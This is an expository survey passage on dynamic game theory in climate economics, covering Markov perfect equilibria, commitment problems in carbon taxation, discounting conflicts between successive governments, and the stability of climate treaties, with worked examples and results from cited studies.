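In the application, γᵢ is the damage that a unit of carbon does to the global north or the global south. Both burn a polluting input to produce goods, but the north has better technology. They can also spend resources on removing carbon, and the north can pay to improve the south's production or its removal technology.

When the benefit is the logarithm of consumption, the emissions that country i causes by producing its consumption goods are 1/(γᵢΦ) in the Nash equilibrium. A planner who cannot move goods between the countries but counts the damage to both would choose 1/((γ₁ + γ₂)Φ) for each. With equally vulnerable countries, self-interest thus doubles these emissions. Boucekkine and colleagues also find that the south receives less help with carbon removal than is efficient and invests too little in it. (In their introduction they describe Nash emissions as lower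 than optimal, but their numerical results show the opposite.)

The formula also explains why total emissions rise when vulnerability is unequal, even if the two countries' combined vulnerability stays the same. In the numerical example, γ is first 0.0125 for both countries, then 0.0075 for the north and 0.0175 for the south. The sum is the same in both cases, so the planner's choice does not change. But the north's emissions from consumption rise by 67 per cent, while the south's fall by only 29 per cent, and the total rises by 19 per cent.

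Countries may also discount the future differently. Each country then uses its own Φ, and the static games are no harder to solve. A planner who respects both discount rates has a more complicated task, because the weight on the less patient country's payoff shrinks faster. If the south's discount rate is 20 per cent higher than the north's, the planner lets consumption decline over time in the south and rise in the north.

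The loss from not cooperating depends heavily on the form of the benefit. When the value of extra consumption falls only slowly as consumption rises, the Nash equilibrium ends more than 5 °C warmer than the global planner's solution. With logarithmic benefits the gap is less than 2 °C, and it shrinks quickly when the value of extra consumption falls faster than that. Boucekkine and colleagues did not calibrate the example, so these temperatures are illustrations, not forecasts. They do prove that the dynamic game is equivalent to the static ones.

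### Random temperatures and decisions every two years

A model with random shocks, several state variables and steep damage generally has neither an exact solution nor a single equation for the emission rule. The remaining option is to divide the possible states into a grid and work backwards from a final date. *Strategic interactions and uncertainty in decisions to curb greenhouse gas emissions* (Insley, Snoddon and Forsyth, 2020) does this for two large regions.

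Each region emits a whole number of billion tonnes of carbon a year, from 0 to 10, and the benefit of emitting is quadratic. Damage grows exponentially with temperature. Temperature moves towards a level that depends on the carbon stock, but it is also subject to random shocks, which alone would give it a long-run standard deviation of about 0.4 °C. The regions revise their emissions every two years for 150 years, after which the world economy no longer adds carbon to the air.

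At each decision date, the regions play a *Stackelberg* (leader–follower) game, in which one region chooses first and the other responds immediately. The computer finds the follower's best response to each of the leader's options, then picks the leader's best option given those responses. It repeats this for every combination of temperature, carbon stock and current emissions on the grid. Between decision dates, it solves the equations for how the two regions' values change as carbon accumulates and temperature fluctuates.

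| Results from 1 °C of warming | Leader–follower game | Joint planner |
|---|---|---|
| Median warming after 50 years | 2.50 °C | 2.12 °C |
| Median warming after 100 years | 3.67 °C | 2.96 °C |
| Total expected payoff of both regions | 2,068 | 3,206 |
| Total expected payoff with shocks three times as large | 558 | 2,081 |

Larger shocks make both the regions and the planner cut emissions, because exponential damage makes an unusually hot period very harmful. Larger shocks also increase the gain from cooperation, from about 1,140 to 1,520. In the linear-quadratic game, random shocks of constant size lower the payoffs but don't change the rule.

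The shape of the damage function matters even more. Insley and colleagues chose quadratic, cubic and exponential versions that give almost the same damage up to 3 °C of warming. With quadratic damage, each region emits 9 billion tonnes a year out of a possible 10, and the joint planner hardly reduces emissions either. With exponential damage, the regions stop emitting when the carbon stock is high enough. The warming observed so far is not enough to determine which version is right, so much of the policy advice drawn from the model depends on assumed damage at temperatures nobody has experienced.

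If the follower suffers more from warming than the leader, the follower emits less, and the leader's response depends on how much carbon is already in the air. At low carbon stocks, the leader takes advantage of the follower's lower emissions and emits more than it would if both regions were equally vulnerable. At a warming of 1 °C and stocks above about 1,700 billion tonnes, it emits less than it would in that case. Insley and colleagues explain that the leader can then expect its own cuts to help avert disaster, because the follower will not undo them. A linear rule cannot produce this reversal, because its slope is the same at every stock.

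### When no pair of choices is an equilibrium

Insley and colleagues use a leader–follower game partly because it always has a solution. If the regions choose simultaneously, there may be no pair of emissions levels at which each is a best response to the other. Suppose region 1 wants to limit its emissions only if region 2 does too, while region 2 wants to limit its emissions only if region 1 does not. One region will then always want to change its choice. If region 1 moves first, it can predict region 2's response to each option and choose the option with the better result.

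At each decision date, Insley and colleagues check every state on their grid for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of emissions choices that are best responses to each other. They find one in only about 25 per cent of the states. Of the leader–follower solutions, 8 to 9 per cent are also Nash equilibria. If the choices stay the same when the other region leads, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, because each region's emissions are a best response to the other's.

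General theorems do not rule out such failures. Random shocks can guarantee a well-behaved solution to this type of game only if they affect every state variable independently. Here they affect temperature directly but not the carbon stock, so Insley and colleagues did not expect an equilibrium to exist everywhere.

The figure of 25 per cent gives equal weight to all states on the grid, including carbon stocks of up to 10,000 billion tonnes and temperatures that the world is very unlikely to reach. It also excludes random choices. John Nash proved in 1950 that a simultaneous game with finitely many options always has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, although a government could hardly choose its climate policy at random. Each test also assumes that the regions will return to the leader–follower game at the next date. The tests therefore do not prove that the full game with simultaneous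 choices lacks a Markov perfect equilibrium, or that a pair that passes is part of one.

The reported emissions also depend on how many emission levels the regions can choose from. When Insley and colleagues allowed only four levels instead of eleven, the regions usually emitted less, and payoffs changed noticeably if the regions differed. Going from eleven levels to twenty-one made little difference. A finer grid of temperatures and carbon stocks also gave similar results. These checks make a numerical error less likely, but they cannot show whether the game has other solutions.

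## Leaders, changing discount rates and treaties

An open-loop plan in the basic model stops being optimal only if the stock departs from its expected path. In some other climate problems, someone wants to revise the plan even though everyone has followed it and the stock is as expected. A government may want to lower a carbon tax once firms have acted on its announcement. A later government may weigh the future differently from the one that made the plan, and a treaty member may come to prefer other terms.

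### A tax announced in advance

Suppose a government wants firms to invest in cleaner equipment before a carbon tax takes effect. Each tonne of carbon does 40 euros of damage. A firm can avoid k tonnes by investing k²/2 euros now, and another b tonnes by spending b²/2 euros later to change its operations. Its competitors copy the equipment, so the investment also avoids k tonnes elsewhere.

A firm that expects a tax of τ invests until the last tonne avoided costs τ, so k = τ. Later it chooses b the same way. It ignores the tonnes its competitors save, so a tax of 40 leads to too little investment. If the government could commit to a tax, it would announce 60, which maximises 40(2k + b) − k²/2 − b²/2 when k = b = τ.

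Once the equipment is in place, the tax affects only b. At a tax of 60 euros, the last tonne avoided costs a firm 60 euros but prevents only 40 euros of damage, so the government would rather charge 40.

| | Tax charged | k | b | Net gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise of 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Government surprises firms with 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 3,800 |
| Firms foresee 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 3,200 |
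| Tax of 40 and investment subsidy of 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 4,000 |

The third row is the Markov perfect solution, which we find by working backwards. The government will charge 40 whatever firms have invested, so firms invest 40. Lack of commitment costs 400 per firm compared with a promise the government keeps.

The announced plan fails even weak time consistency, because the government abandons it although no one has deviated from it. An open-loop equilibrium with simultaneous choices is always weakly time consistent, but a leader's plan may not be, because followers respond in advance to what the leader announces. Firms would have invested less if the government had announced 40 at the start.

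Simaan and Cruz discovered this problem in leader–follower differential games in 1973. Kydland and Prescott described it for economic policy in a 1977 paper that contributed to their 2004 Nobel prize. As de Zeeuw explains, a government planning a later policy counts its effect on people's earlier decisions, but leaves that effect out when the later date arrives. In the example, raising the announced tax slightly above 60 brings a gain of 20 per euro through extra investment and a loss of 20 through excessive later cuts, but only the loss remains after firms have invested.

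The advance plan and the later choice agree if the later policy has no effect on earlier decisions, or if a small change in those decisions would bring no net gain. An investment subsidy meets the second condition. With a subsidy of 40 per tonne, firms invest 80. The last unit then costs as much as the damage it prevents, so the government has no reason to promise a tax above 40. *Climate Policy without Commitment* (2010) likewise concludes that the inconsistency disappears if the government can optimally subsidise research into clean technology.

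The loss from being unable to commit is much larger if the government cannot tax carbon at all. *Second-Best Renewable Subsidies to De-carbonize the Economy* (Rezai and van der Ploeg, 2016) studies a government that can only subsidise renewable energy, which becomes cheaper as producers gain experience. A government that can commit promises subsidies above the value of that experience. Owners of fossil fuel then sell faster, because they expect their reserves to lose value, but they leave more in the ground for good. A government that cannot commit sets the subsidy only equal to the value of the experience.

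| | Carbon burned (billion tonnes) | Peak warming | Welfare loss, as a share of one year's initial GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and subsidy | 320 | 2.1 °C | 0 |
| Subsidy with commitment | 380 | 2.3 °C | 7% |
| Subsidy without commitment | 1,080 | 3.5 °C | 95% |
| No policy | 2,500 | 5.1 °C | about 600% |

### Leaders that cannot move the follower's shadow price

In a differential game, a leader's announcements influence the follower through the follower's shadow price of the state, which depends on everything the follower expects the leader to do. Mino (2001), in *On Time Consistency in Stackelberg Differential Games*, describes time inconsistency in terms of this price. At the start, the leader chooses its announcements so that a small change in the price would not benefit it. Later along the announced path, such a change generally would benefit the leader, so it would announce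 something different if it could choose again.

Mino proves that the problem disappears if the follower's total payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on the current state and a part that depends only on the leader's plan. The shadow price is the derivative of this payoff with respect to the state, so it does not depend on the second part and the leader cannot influence it.

The basic model satisfies this condition when damage is linear, since the follower's shadow cost is then κ/(ρ + δ) whatever the leader plans. It fails the condition when damage is quadratic, because a leading country can then announce heavy emissions for later years, which raises the follower's shadow cost and makes the follower emit less in the early years. Once the early years have passed, the leader would rather emit less than it announced.

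The condition can also hold by coincidence. In one of Mino's cases, a household's utility is the logarithm of its consumption, and the government's policy affects the return on the household's capital. If the household expects a lower return, saving becomes less attractive, but the household is also poorer, which gives it a reason to consume less. The two effects cancel, so the household always consumes the same fraction of its capital.

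Following Xie, Cellini and colleagues call a game *uncontrollable* when the leader has no such influence. They propose checking whether the leader's action appears in the condition for the follower's best action. This test has the same weakness as their test for state-redundant games, because the leader can also influence the follower indirectly, through the costate.

### Governments that disagree with their successors

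With a constant discount rate, a government weighs 2060 against 2070 the same way today as it will in 2060. People may not think about distant dates this way. *Carbon prices for the next thousand years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2013) cites a survey in which 376 people were willing to pay as much to prevent ecosystem losses 150 years away as losses 60 years away. If the discount rate is lower for more distant dates, today's government wants later governments to be more patient than they will be.

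A single country with linear damage illustrates the conflict. Let α = 1, δ = 0.05 and damage be 0.04x, and suppose that every government gives a payoff t years ahead the weight

0.8e^(−0.05t) + 0.2e^(−0.001t).

The government then discounts at about 4 per cent a year at first and close to 0.1 per cent in the distant future. The shadow cost of carbon is 0.04 × (0.8/0.1 + 0.2/0.051), or about 0.48, so today's government emits 0.52 a year. If it could also choose emissions for 50 years from now, it would choose 0.31, because its weights that far ahead depend mostly on the low rate. But the government in office then will apply the high rate to its own near future and emit 0.52.

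To solve such a problem, economists treat successive governments as different players. In the simplest version, each government gives utility k periods ahead the weight βθᵏ, with β below 1, so it treats the step from today to tomorrow differently from all later steps. If u(a, x) is the payoff in one period and x⁺ the next period's stock, a Markov perfect equilibrium is a rule φ(x) such that, at every stock, a = φ(x) maximises

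u(a, x) + βθW(x⁺), where W(x) = u(φ(x), x) + θW(x⁺).

In the second equation, x⁺ is the stock that follows when the government uses the rule φ. W is the value today's government places on what its successors will do, but the successors do not maximise W. If β = 1, all governments agree and the two equations reduce to the Bellman equation. Karp (2004), in *Global Warming and Hyperbolic Discounting*, analyses this equilibrium for a stock pollutant, including the linear-quadratic case.

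### What the disagreement does to carbon prices

Gerlagh and Liski apply the idea to a growing economy in which each generation chooses how much to save and how much fossil fuel to use. They set the discount rates so that, in every row below except the last, the economy saves 25 per cent of its output and looks the same to an outside observer.

| Short-term discount rate | Long-term discount rate | Carbon price in 2010, euros per tonne of CO₂ |
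|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8.4 |
| 2.35% | 1% | 16.1 |
| 2.55% | 0.5% | 29.5 |
| 2.71% | 0.1% | 116.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 151.8 |

The first row corresponds to William Nordhaus's assumptions and the last to Nicholas Stern's. Under Stern's, the economy saves 30 per cent of its output, which Gerlagh and Liski consider unrealistic. With a falling discount rate, a government can save as people actually do and still set a carbon price close to Stern's.

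A government that saves more leaves capital to a successor that will pass on less of it than today's government would like. A cut in emissions, however, benefits distant generations directly, and later governments have no reason to undo it, so cutting emissions lets today's government commit part of its wealth to the distant future. In *Consistent climate policies* (2017), the journal version of the work, this commitment value raises the emission tax by a factor of 20.

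A government that inferred a single discount rate of 2 per cent from people's savings would set the carbon price at 8.4 euros in each of the first four rows. Gerlagh and Liski prove that if climate change is slow enough, imposing this rule on present and future governments would make today's generation worse off. The rule would move later carbon prices further from those today's generation wants.

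The result depends heavily on how long carbon stays in the air. In Gerlagh and Liski's model, about 16 per cent of emissions never leave the atmosphere, and damage peaks 60 to 70 years after the emission. In the single-country example above, carbon decays at 5 per cent a year, so adding the low long-run discount rate raises carbon's shadow cost by only 19 per cent.

Under Gerlagh and Liski's assumptions, governments also do not react to one another, because the best level of emissions does not depend on how much carbon earlier governments left behind. The same is true in the basic model with linear damage. *Carbon Taxes and Climate Commitment with Non-constant Time Preference* (Iverson and Karp, 2021) relaxes these assumptions and finds that with convex damage, reactions between successive governments lower the optimal carbon tax by 45 per cent.

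The mechanism resembles the offset between countries. If today's government emits more, its successors face a larger stock and cut their emissions. With a constant discount rate, their cuts would bring today's government no first-order gain, because they would already be choosing the emissions it wanted. When the discount rate falls with distance into the future, successors emit more than today's government would like, so it benefits from their cuts and has less reason to make its own.

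Iverson and Karp (2017), in a draft with the same title, give tax levels for several cases. With logarithmic utility, the first tax is 126 dollars per tonne of carbon if damage is roughly linear in the stock and 151 dollars (about 41 dollars per tonne of CO₂) if damage is convex. The convex version triples the damage at 6 °C of warming, but the tax rises by only 20 per cent, partly because of the reactions. When the value of extra consumption falls faster as people become richer, the two taxes are 30 and 39 dollars per tonne of carbon.

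### The value of binding one's successors

Iverson and Karp also ask what a government would gain if it could fix its successors' policies. In the published version, doing so for 100 years adds less than 2 per cent to the value of climate policy. In the draft's simplest case, permanent commitment adds about 17 per cent. Today's government disagrees little with its immediate successors and much more with distant ones, so a short commitment resolves only the minor disagreements. Iverson and Karp conclude that searching for a commitment device is probably futile, because a short commitment is worth little and a long one would be hard to devise.

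The result is similar in the single-country example, where fixing emissions for the next 100 years would give today's government only about 5 per cent of the gain from fixing them forever.

This does not contradict Gerlagh and Liski's large commitment value, which measures how much more an emissions cut is worth because its effects last, whether or not today's government can control later policy. In *Climate Policy Commitment Devices*, Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues (2017) tested a more direct commitment device in a laboratory game in which successive generations extract fossil fuel. Players extracted less when they could pay for it.

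There may be many equilibria, as in the game between countries. Iverson and Karp select the one that is the limit of equilibria in games with a final date, while Gerlagh and Liski use the one whose rules have the same form as under a constant discount rate.

### Sharing the gains from a treaty

Countries that sign a treaty agree on emissions and on how to divide the gains. Each country may find the division fair at the start, but bargaining positions change as carbon accumulates.

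In the version of the running example where country 2 suffers no damage, only country 2 emits without a treaty. Starting from a clean atmosphere, the payoffs are −60 for country 1 and 10 for country 2. If the countries maximise their joint payoff instead, each emits 0.30 a year at first, the stock settles at 2.11, and the joint payoff rises from −50 to 1.8. Country 2 will take part only if country 1 pays it to.

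If country 1 paid everything on the first day, country 2 would then have no reason to stay in the treaty. Its benefit is at most 0.25 a year while it keeps to the treaty, but 0.5 a year if it leaves.

Spreading the payments out removes this temptation, but a level payment causes another problem. If the countries agree to split the gain from cooperation equally, country 2 is entitled at the start to a total payoff of 35.9. Its own benefit from emitting is worth 1.7 of this, and a payment of 1.71 a year covers the rest. Once the stock reaches 2.11, country 1 would lose more from a breakdown of the treaty than before, because its payoff without a treaty has fallen to −67. An equal split of the remaining gain would then give country 2 a payoff of 38.5, but the level payment leaves it with 35.2. Country 2 would still rather stay than leave, but it could ask to reopen the agreement, citing the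 equal split that both countries accepted at the start.

Yeung and Petrosyan, in *Subgame Consistent Solution for a Cooperative Differential Game of Climate Change Control*, require the agreed principle of division to hold throughout the treaty. We can work out what this means for the example. Let W(x) be the joint payoff under the treaty and Vᵢ(x) country i's payoff in the Markov perfect equilibrium that would follow a breakdown. With an equal split, country i's claim is

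ξᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) + [W(x) − V₁(x) − V₂(x)]/2.

By the same asset-pricing rule as in the Bellman equation, country i's income under the treaty, including its own benefit and damage, must be

ρξᵢ(x) − ξᵢ′(x)dx/dt

at every date. In the example, country 1's payment to country 2 starts at 0.85 a year and rises to 1.87. The early payments are lower because country 2's claim is still growing. At every date, both countries expect more from the rest of the treaty than from ending it, and neither can object that the division has become unequal.

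Yeung and Petrosyan's model has many unequal countries, which choose taxes, clean-up efforts and production technologies. At fixed dates, the climate may worsen randomly and irreversibly. The division of the gains from cooperation must remain acceptable in every climate condition that can arise while the countries follow the treaty. Yeung and Petrosyan call this property *subgame consistency*, and criticise agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol for not guaranteeing that members will be better off throughout.

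Subgame consistency is weaker than subgame perfection, because it covers only situations that can arise when everybody has kept to the treaty. In the example, at a stock of 2.11, an extra unit of carbon raises country 2's claim by 1.34, because it worsens country 1's position if the treaty ends. If the countries recalculated the claims after a breach, country 2 would profit from polluting more. The treaty therefore also needs a penalty for breaches. Ending the treaty would be a large enough penalty, since country 2 would lose 28.5, while cheating would gain it only 0.45 a year until country 1 noticed.

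### Investment before the next negotiation

*Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) studies treaties in which countries can negotiate emissions but not investments in clean technology. The model has a stock of pollution and a stock of technology for each country, yet its symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium is unique. Countries invest too little when a treaty is short or close to expiring.

Suppose clean technology will save a country 40 per unit installed, and r units cost r²/2. The country should install 40 units, for a net gain of 800. But if negotiators meet before the country can use the technology, they may ask it for deeper emission cuts because its cuts have become cheap. If the country expects to lose half the saving this way, it installs only 20 units. The total net gain is then 600, of which the country keeps 200.

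Harstad's remedy is to make a short treaty more demanding than it would otherwise be and tighten its limits towards the end. Clean technology is worth more to a country with a tight limit, so it invests more. If the countries can renegotiate before the treaty expires, such a treaty can lead to the best outcome.

Yeung and Petrosyan avoid the problem by letting the countries choose technologies jointly. If each country chose its own technology, a rule that kept dividing the gain equally could make the problem worse, because a country that invested would have to share the gain from its investment with the other members.

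### A world with one country

A single world government would need no treaty and would not have to consider how other countries react to its emissions. It could still be tempted to lower a tax after firms had invested, unless it could also subsidise the investment. It would still disagree with its successors if its discount rate were lower for the more distant future. Gerlagh and Liski, and Iverson and Karp, model the world this way, with one climate policy at each date. Their carbon prices therefore reflect the conflict between generations but not each country's incentive to ignore the damage it does to others.

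## The case for and against assuming Markov strategies

Every Markov perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect, but many subgame-perfect equilibria use strategies that are not Markov. In the running example, suppose both countries follow the cooperative plan and agree that, if either breaks it, both will switch permanently to the linear rule 0.5 − 0.1x. This threat is credible because the linear rules are an equilibrium from every stock. At the cooperative steady state of 1.08, each country's payoff from then on is about 0.01, compared with −3.10 after a breach. A country that emitted 1 a year instead of 0.027 would gain at most 0.47 a year, even if the extra carbon did it no harm. The breach would therefore have to go unnoticed for more than five years before the country could gain from it.

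An economist who considers only Markov strategies excludes this arrangement, even though it makes both countries much better off than the linear equilibrium does. The arrangement is subgame perfect, so the economist needs another reason to exclude it.

### Which parts of the past count

In most models, the economist chooses the state variables. Maskin and Tirole call this practice largely ad hoc and instead derive the state from the players' payoffs.

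Maskin and Tirole sort all possible histories into groups. A strategy respects the sorting if it prescribes the same action after every history in a group. The sorting is *consistent* if, whenever the other players' strategies respect it, each player ranks its options for the rest of the game the same way after any two histories in the same group. Putting every history in its own group is always consistent, but players then have to remember everything. Maskin and Tirole use the coarsest consistent sorting, and its groups are the *payoff-relevant states*. There is only one such sorting, because a player needs to remember less when the others remember less. If two sortings are consistent, players can merge all the groups that either of them merges.

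In the basic model with quadratic damage, each level of the stock forms one group. A coarser sorting that recorded only whether the stock was above or below 2 would fail, because an extra unit of carbon does more damage at a stock of 4 than at 3, even if the other countries treat the two levels alike. A finer sorting that also recorded who emitted the carbon would be consistent but more detailed than necessary.

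### Reasons for ignoring the rest

Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction to Markov strategies partly on practical grounds. It often removes many equilibria, which sharpens a model's predictions, and it lets researchers isolate the effect of a state variable such as the carbon stock. Markov models also have fewer parameters to estimate, and researchers can simulate them and test whether people use Markov strategies.

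They also argue on principle that Markov strategies are the simplest strategies consistent with rationality, since no player pays attention to a past event merely because the others do. Players behave the same way in any two situations that give them the same choices and preferences, however those situations arose. Minor causes also have minor effects, because only significant parts of the past influence what players do.

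These arguments are weaker in the climate game than in many others. Assuming Markov strategies still leaves infinitely many equilibria in the running example, and some of them violate the principle that minor causes should have minor effects. In the coordination trap with a jump at a stock of 3, a tiny amount of extra carbon lowers each country's payoff from −1.7 to −5.25. The principle supports continuous rules such as the linear one better than it supports Markov rules in general.

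Maskin and Tirole point out a discontinuity in their definition. Behaviour may depend on a past event that changes later payoffs even minutely, but not on one that leaves them unchanged. By altering the payoffs very slightly, a modeller could make almost any event relevant, and the restriction would no longer exclude anything. They respond by considering only those equilibria of the altered game that lie close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original, and they prove that such equilibria exist for almost all games of the kind they study.

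### Governments that remember

Governments keep records of broken promises and use them to predict what others will do. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, in a passage that Maskin and Tirole quote, objected that stationary strategies rule out this kind of learning from experience. If a bargainer who is supposed always to demand half of the gains has demanded 60 per cent 17 times in a row, the opponent must still expect a demand for half next time.

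Maskin and Tirole reply that such learning belongs in a game where players are unsure of each other's preferences. The state then includes each player's beliefs about the others, which players revise as they observe behaviour. If a government breaks a climate promise, for example, others may conclude that it cares less about damage than they thought. Its past conduct then affects what they do, even if they use Markov strategies.

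The reply does not cover governments that remember a breach in order to punish it. Dutta and Radner (2009), in *A strategic analysis of global warming*, calculate what such punishment could achieve. Time in their model passes in years, and a fraction m of the carbon stock g remains from one year to the next. Country i receives hᵢ(aᵢ) − cᵢg a year, where the benefit hᵢ has diminishing returns and damage is linear in the stock. With a discount factor of b, one more unit of emissions costs the country

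Dᵢ = bcᵢ / (1 − bm)

over all later years, whatever the stock. In the simplest Markov perfect equilibrium, each country emits a constant amount aᵢ*, at which its marginal benefit equals Dᵢ. Dutta and Radner call this equilibrium business as usual, although each country takes account of the damage to itself. At the global optimum, the marginal benefit equals the sum of all countries' D.

Now suppose the countries agree on lower emissions ãᵢ and return to aᵢ* forever if anyone cheats. A country keeps to the agreement if

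bDᵢ × (total cut by the others) ≥ [hᵢ(aᵢ*) − Dᵢaᵢ*] − [hᵢ(ãᵢ) − Dᵢãᵢ].

The right-hand side is the net yearly cost of the country's own cut. The left-hand side is the damage it avoids because the others cut too, discounted by one year because they respond to cheating a year late. Some cut is always possible, however impatient the countries are, because a country that starts from aᵢ* loses almost nothing by cutting slightly and gains substantially from similar cuts abroad. The loss is small because the country's last unit of emissions was worth no more than the damage it did to the country.

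The numbers come from a calibration by Sangwon Park, who grouped 184 countries into eight regions and used 1998 as the base year. The discount factor is 0.97.

| Billion tonnes of carbon a year | Markov perfect equilibrium | Global optimum | Lowest sustainable emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| China | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
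| World | 6.18 | 4.93 | 4.36 |

The threat could support a total cut of 29 per cent, more than the optimal 20 per cent, but it could not support the optimum itself because one region, Eastern Europe, would not cut enough. Eastern Europe used energy so inefficiently that the optimum requires it to cut by 39 per cent, and it would accept at most 27 per cent.

Differences in damage between countries can also limit what the threat achieves. In a two-country version of their model, Dutta and Radner shift damage from one country to the other while keeping the total constant. Beyond some point, the countries' combined payoff falls because the country with less to lose will no longer accept the optimal cut.

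Returning to the old equilibrium hurts the punishers as well as the offender, so the countries would be tempted to forgive. Dutta and Radner's harshest punishment addresses this. For one year, the other countries emit even more than under business as usual. Afterwards they keep larger emission quotas at the offender's expense, which compensates them for the bad year. With this threat, the best equilibrium still has constant emissions, and it reaches the global optimum if the countries are patient enough. Dutta and Radner did not calculate how patient they must be.

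All these punishments require governments to know who cheated. A government with a Markov strategy needs to measure only the carbon stock, so Dutta and Radner's Markov equilibria remain equilibria even if countries cannot observe each other's emissions. The case for punishment also depends on how much better the optimum is than the Markov equilibrium. In the calibration, moving to the optimum raises world income net of climate damage by only 0.11 per cent. If damage is five times as high, the gain is 1.95 per cent, and if the discount factor is also 0.995, it is 9 per cent.

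### Choosing the state

Dutta and Radner's model has linear damage, so the carbon stock is not a payoff-relevant state under Maskin and Tirole's definition, and only the business-as-usual equilibrium is strictly Markov.

Dutta and Radner use the usual, looser definition, under which a Markov rule may depend on the stock, and find other equilibria. In one, the countries bring the stock to the global optimum if it starts below that level, but emit at the business-as-usual rate if it starts above. Dutta and Radner call the upper region a greenhouse trap. A country holds back at the optimum only because the others would emit more if the stock rose, and the others would do so only because everyone expects it. Maskin and Tirole wanted to exclude this kind of mutual expectation.

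If the damage function were slightly curved, the stock would be payoff-relevant, and the same sort of trap might then count as Markov even by the strict definition. Whether an equilibrium counts as Markov can therefore depend on curvature too small to measure. Maskin and Tirole's answer to small changes in payoffs applies here too, and would mean favouring an equilibrium in which emissions hardly respond to the stock.

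The modeller also decides what affects payoffs, and the accuracy of a Markov model's predictions depends on that choice. If each member of a treaty pays a deposit and loses it after a breach, the breach changes later payoffs, and a record of compliance becomes part of the state. Without the deposit, the record is not part of the state, and Markov strategies cannot depend on it. Similarly, a model that leaves out power stations treats a country with many new coal plants like one with none, provided the carbon stock is the same.

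### Governments that respond slowly

A Markov rule in continuous time requires every government to observe the stock at each moment and adjust its emissions at once. De Zeeuw notes that open-loop plans remain relevant if it is costly to observe the state, process the information and reconsider the strategy.

A country can lose little by keeping its old timetable after the stock jumps. In the running example, revising the timetable after a jump from 2.11 to 2.5 gained the country only 0.012, equal to about nine days of the highest possible benefit from emitting. For a jump to 2.2, the gain equals about half a day of that benefit, and a government might reasonably not bother to revise.

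Delay matters more than the cost of revision, because it changes incentives even without a shock. At the linear steady state of 4, country 1's shadow cost is 0.9 if country 2 reacts to extra carbon at once and 1.8 if it never reacts. If country 2 began to follow its rule only after five years, the shadow cost would be 1.25, and a delay of about seven years would put it halfway between 0.9 and 1.8. With either delay, the shadow cost exceeds 1, the value of the first unit of emissions, so country 1 would want to stop emitting at this stock. The linear equilibrium therefore overstates pollution if laws and power stations commit governments to their plans for many years.

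### Short-sighted governments

Some governments may not look ahead at all. This is an objection to assuming that each country chooses a best reply, but it is not by itself an objection to Markov strategies, since a country that always emits α follows a Markov rule, although a poor one.

Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán add short-sighted countries to the basic model in *The impact of foresight in a transboundary pollution game*. A short-sighted country emits α at every stock because its government cannot or will not regulate, even if it knows how carbon accumulates. The other countries know this and choose their best rules. The paper then examines what happens if one short-sighted country acquires foresight.

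When a short-sighted country becomes farsighted, it cuts its emissions, and the countries that were already farsighted respond by emitting more. Total emissions can rise at first. With two countries and the parameters of the running example, except that γ is 0.025, a farsighted country emits nothing while a short-sighted one emits 1 a year. If both are farsighted, each emits 0.55 a year in a clean atmosphere, for a total of 1.10. The carbon stock eventually settles at 5.8 instead of 20, because farsighted countries cut their emissions as carbon accumulates. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán prove that foresight lowers the long-run stock with two countries, and find the same in simulations with more countries.

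Acquiring foresight can leave a country worse off. One of their examples has ten farsighted countries and one short-sighted country. Starting from a clean atmosphere, their formulas give the short-sighted country a payoff of −18.42, and −18.48 if it becomes farsighted. The loss is only 0.3 per cent, but it means that the country has no reason of its own to start regulating. If the stock is already at its long-run level of about 34, foresight raises the payoff slightly. (In their introduction they associate the loss with a large stock, but their calculations show that it occurs at a small one.)

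At a starting stock of about 19, the country would break even, losing in the early years and gaining later. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán therefore suggest that a loan might be enough to persuade it to regulate. In their simulations, all the other countries gain when it regulates, which would give those countries a reason to lend.

They also conclude that no country would want to acquire foresight if damage were severe enough. For very severe damage, this holds only if the farsighted countries can remove carbon from the air. In the running example, a short-sighted country 2 gets 4.9 if country 1 can remove carbon, compared with −2.5 if both are farsighted. If emissions cannot be negative, country 2 gets −50 by staying short-sighted, so it has a strong reason to acquire foresight.

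### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people react only to the current state, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and records every choice. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) recruited 129 students at Caltech and Columbia to play a game about a common stock that benefits everyone.

The students played in groups of three or five. Each period, every student received 16 or 20 units, depending on group size, and divided them between private consumption and the common stock, which did not decay. After each period, a die roll gave the game a 75 per cent chance of continuing. In the reversible version, players could also withdraw their share of the stock. As in the climate game, players who expect others to contribute less when the stock is larger have less reason to contribute themselves.

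Players contribute to a shared stock in both versions of the game, but they can withdraw from it in only one. Comparing the versions separates Markov behaviour from the best use of punishments. In the Markov perfect equilibrium that Battaglini and colleagues test, the stock is larger when nobody can withdraw, because players need not fear that others will consume what they contribute. In the best equilibrium with history-dependent strategies, the stock is at least as large when players can withdraw, because withdrawals make harsher punishment possible.

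| Stock after about ten periods | Markov perfect equilibrium | Observed median | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, groups of three | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| Reversible, groups of five | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| Irreversible, groups of three | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| Irreversible, groups of five | 42 | 350 | 800 |

The Markov equilibrium correctly predicts which version leads to the larger stock. Its prediction is also close to the observed stock in the reversible version, where players contributed too much at first and then withdrew most of it. In the irreversible version, the observed stock was at least seven times the predicted one.

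To measure the effect of history, Battaglini and colleagues compared each player's contributions with what the others contributed in the previous period. They classified 69 of the 129 students as conditional cooperators, who gave more after the others had given more. The remaining students, who might have followed Markov strategies, were 46 of the 63 in the reversible version but only 14 of the 66 in the irreversible one. These counts are rough upper limits on how many played the equilibrium, because they include students who always contributed too much. The classification may also exaggerate the role of history in the irreversible version. Contributions there declined as the stock grew, so a student who reacted only to the stock could appear to be following the others. However, a separate analysis that controlled for the stock also found that past contributions mattered.

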